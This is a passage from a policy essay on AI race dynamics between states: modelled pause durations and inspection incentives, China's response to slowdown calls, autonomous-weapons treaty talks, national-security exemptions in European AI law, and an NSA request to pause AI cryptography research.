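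A one-sided pause therefore removes almost as much risk as a mutual one of the same length. But the leader cannot extend it past 12 months, because by then the follower has caught up and the leader has no time left to respond to anything the follower does. If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, so they can pause for longer. After 24 months of mutual restraint the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent, and after 36 months 2.3 percent.

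Why does a six-month lead last 12 months? The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion slows as the follower runs out of things to copy. Let G be the gap, a the follower's own progress per month, and δ the share of the gap that it closes by copying each month. In a simplified version of the model, where a does not change, the follower catches a leader that has stopped after

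T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose the gap is 6 months of normal progress, and the follower advances by 1 month of progress each month, 0.2 through its own research and 0.8 by copying. Then δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and T is about 12 months. The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in about the next six.

Security against theft therefore gives the leader more time. In the full model, halving the rate of diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 18 percent. But Gan does not include the cost of slowing diffusion.

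A badly designed one-sided limit can do harm. Under one rule, the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Without a rival, this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. With a rival racing, it raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late, when its systems are most powerful, and a less careful follower catches up. This supports the strategic argument against that rule, but not against the 12-month pause.

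The percentages deserve little trust. Several of the main inputs, including the 75 percent, are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the results illustrative. The 29 percent figure also depends on the danger ending everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because that country can then protect the world from the other's AI. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent with a one-sided pause, 99 percent with a race, and still 79 percent with a 24-month mutual pause.

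If the leader spends the pause using its computers to serve customers instead of doing safety research, the chance of catastrophe rises from 29 to 71 percent. A more believable result is that a lead gives a country some room for restraint, but only for a limited time.

Roussel and colleagues assume a much lower risk, a 15 percent chance that racing leads to catastrophe, and ask how bad a catastrophe must seem before a state prefers to pause. Racing is most tempting when two countries are nearly level. When one has a clear lead, it may choose to pause while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake. Critics of one-sided limits predict this outcome. In this model, it arises from the countries' different positions in the race, since an uncontrolled system would be equally bad for both. If both countries think the catastrophe would be bad enough, the follower prefers to pause too.

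### When a mutual pause breaks down

A mutual pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months after two. So even if neither country visibly does anything, the agreement can tolerate less delay in detecting cheating as the pause goes on.

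Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough inspection. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating undetected, and 1 if the other side catches it in time and resumes the race. A 32 percent chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than compliance, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At the start, inspectors can provide that chance even if they would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme. After two years, they would have to find it in 15 months on average, but neither country would pay for inspections that take less than 18.

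With these inputs an agreement can last until month 18.9. The table shows how much that date depends on them.

| Change to the assumptions | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Responding to a breach takes an extra month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
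| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In the basic version of the model, the agreement would break down long before 2040. Negotiators could respond by making inspections more frequent as the pause went on, or by limiting the supply of new chips, which the model treats as fixed in advance.

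In the model, the leader also has a version of the problem the United States had with biological weapons. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing. Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, so a greater shared danger does not always make an agreement easier to enforce. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly.

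*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes similar difficulties in 43 game sessions where players took the roles of governments and AI companies. Even when players agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the players risked nothing and the findings rest on the recollections of three people who ran the games. But it suggests that theft and agreements to pause would affect each other.

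### Convincing a rival

A leading state could also keep developing AI but promise not to use it to destroy its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might make such a promise believable. Its concern is that a country expecting to lose its independence to American AI might attack first, even if its fear was mistaken. The United States would therefore offer restraint for its own safety, not as a favour to China or Russia.

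They identify two reasons for rivals to doubt the promise. First, AI could make the United States so powerful that it could break its word with almost no consequences. An aggressive government could behave well until then. Second, governments change, so a sincere promise by one president is little evidence of what the next will do.

A public promise may be too weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments can punish a breach only if they still have some power afterwards. Patell and Guest prefer to combine several measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of AI models and changing who can authorise the models' use. Some of their other ideas would physically prevent an attack, but depend on technology that does not exist yet.

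They conclude that restraint would be hard to prove if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Proving it would be easier under realistic uncertainty, because a rival that is unsure of the danger needs less reassurance to decide against war. That seems right, but in Alibek's account, Soviet specialists thought the United States was lying about having destroyed its biological weapons, even though it had.

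### China's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

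China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published an essay on AI the day before. It listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026) in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen asked for a system to prevent and control such risks. He also wanted new laws on AI research and use, with penalties for stealing data or spreading harmful information, according to a passage quoted by the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*.

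In the translation that Cowhig (2026) published as *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and says China must treat it as a strategic industry. He does not propose slowing down, and he warns that countries ahead in AI might use national security as an excuse to control technology and monopolise standards.

Hengesbaugh argues that a one-party state has strong reasons of its own to keep AI under control, so the United States need not fear that safety rules would simply give China an advantage. He is right that some Chinese restraint does not depend on American restraint, as in the earlier case of a practice that hurts its user. But most of the harms Chen describes come from hostile propaganda, foreign spies and people misusing AI. A government can punish all of these while its companies build more powerful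 systems as fast as they can.

Guo left more room for diplomacy the next day. He said it was important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control" and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for talks. China has rejected a slowdown proposed by American companies, but nobody has yet tested how it would respond to a formal American offer with mutual inspections.

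### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, have made slightly more progress. Since 2012 the United States has had a one-sided rule that requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them.

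In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian diplomat, proposed that states negotiate a treaty on AI weapons and finish a draft by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons. The decision belonged to the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decide by consensus. They met in Geneva in November but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

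On 21 November, governments agreed to start drawing up rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

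These two rivals voted the same way. Each may fear that the other would cheat, but both also want to keep weapons they expect to be useful, and their votes don't show how much each motive mattered. Many of the 163 countries have no such weapons, so they gave up little by voting in favor.

A treaty would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Governments could more easily check a ban on a visible type of weapon than a rule about who decides to fire.

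### National-security exemptions

Existing AI laws mostly avoid this problem by leaving defence out. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption also covers private companies that supply systems only for these purposes. If a police force later uses such a system against ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

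The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations. The United States, Britain and the EU all signed the convention.

The exemptions weaken the claim that these rules disarm Europe, because a French intelligence agency can develop AI to analyse intercepted messages without following the AI Act. They also leave the rules with nothing to offer China and Russia in return for restraint. Europe is still at some strategic disadvantage if the Act slows civilian companies whose technology the armed forces later need, but the exemptions are evidence that governments had noticed the strategic argument before they signed.

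The EU AI Act's national security exemption weakens protection at home. If a government calls a surveillance system a national security matter, the Act's requirements no longer apply, and citizens must rely on constitutional courts and the European Court of Human Rights. The exemption may be reasonable for a missile defence system, but it is harder to justify for software used to monitor a country's own population, because limiting that software would give a rival little advantage.

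### The request to pause cryptography research

In late 2026 the American government asked American companies for one-sided restraint. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

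The companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government that their AI was progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

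On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, had argued against one the day before. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose weaknesses carefully but thinks slowing the research would be a mistake, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Testing a cipher also strengthens it in the long run, since engineers can only replace the weak parts they know about.

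Gan's distinction between copying and independent research helps predict whom a pause would delay. A pause delays Chinese researchers if they would learn of an attack mainly by stealing it from an American company, but it mostly delays the Americans if the Chinese are close to finding the attack themselves. Outsiders do not know which is true. In either case, keeping a finding secret for some months while banks and governments change their systems could be useful, and it doesn't require stopping the research.

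Delay also cannot protect encrypted messages that a foreign agency may already have stored in the hope of reading them later, because new encryption will not help those. The sooner defenders know that a cipher is weak, the fewer messages they will send with it.

Other governments are unlikely to see the request as restraint. The NSA protects American secrets, but it also breaks foreign codes, and it would stay close to any research that continued. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States was trying to keep a new weapon to itself. An offer to share the weaknesses with the people who maintain international encryption standards would be more convincing, though the NSA would then lose any chance to exploit those weaknesses.

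### Spying and migration compared

Spy agencies, like biological weapons programs, work in secret, deny what they do, and can use the same equipment for permitted and forbidden purposes. A state should therefore adopt a one-sided limit on spying only if it can live with the result when rivals cheat. The American ban on stealing secrets for companies meets that test fairly easily, because the government still collects what it needs for itself, but a promise to stop intercepting Russian military communications would fail it.

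Bush's 1991 approach is harder to copy for spying. An army can show that it has removed its weapons from a foreign base, but an intelligence agency cannot easily show that it has stopped listening without revealing how it listened. The 2015 Obama–Xi understanding had this weakness. Gan's point about shrinking response time probably applies to spying too. As AI lets agencies search stolen data faster, each month of undetected cheating yields more, so an agreement would need increasingly fast detection.

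The 1991 method is easier to use for migration because admissions are largely visible. A government can announce that it will take more refugees, invite its neighbours to do the same, see within months whether they have, and stop if they haven't. But Bush and Gorbachev each gained from the other's cuts. The Global Compact for Migration shows that governments promise little when they expect no such gain, even if compliance would be easy to check.

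Gan's model leaves out the harm that keeping out foreign scientists would do to the leader's own research. A government might still read the model as a reason to exclude them, since people carry ideas and a lead lasts longer when ideas spread slowly. The American immigration quotas of the 1920s suggest that this harm can be large, and a country that slows its rival's learning may slow its own work by more.
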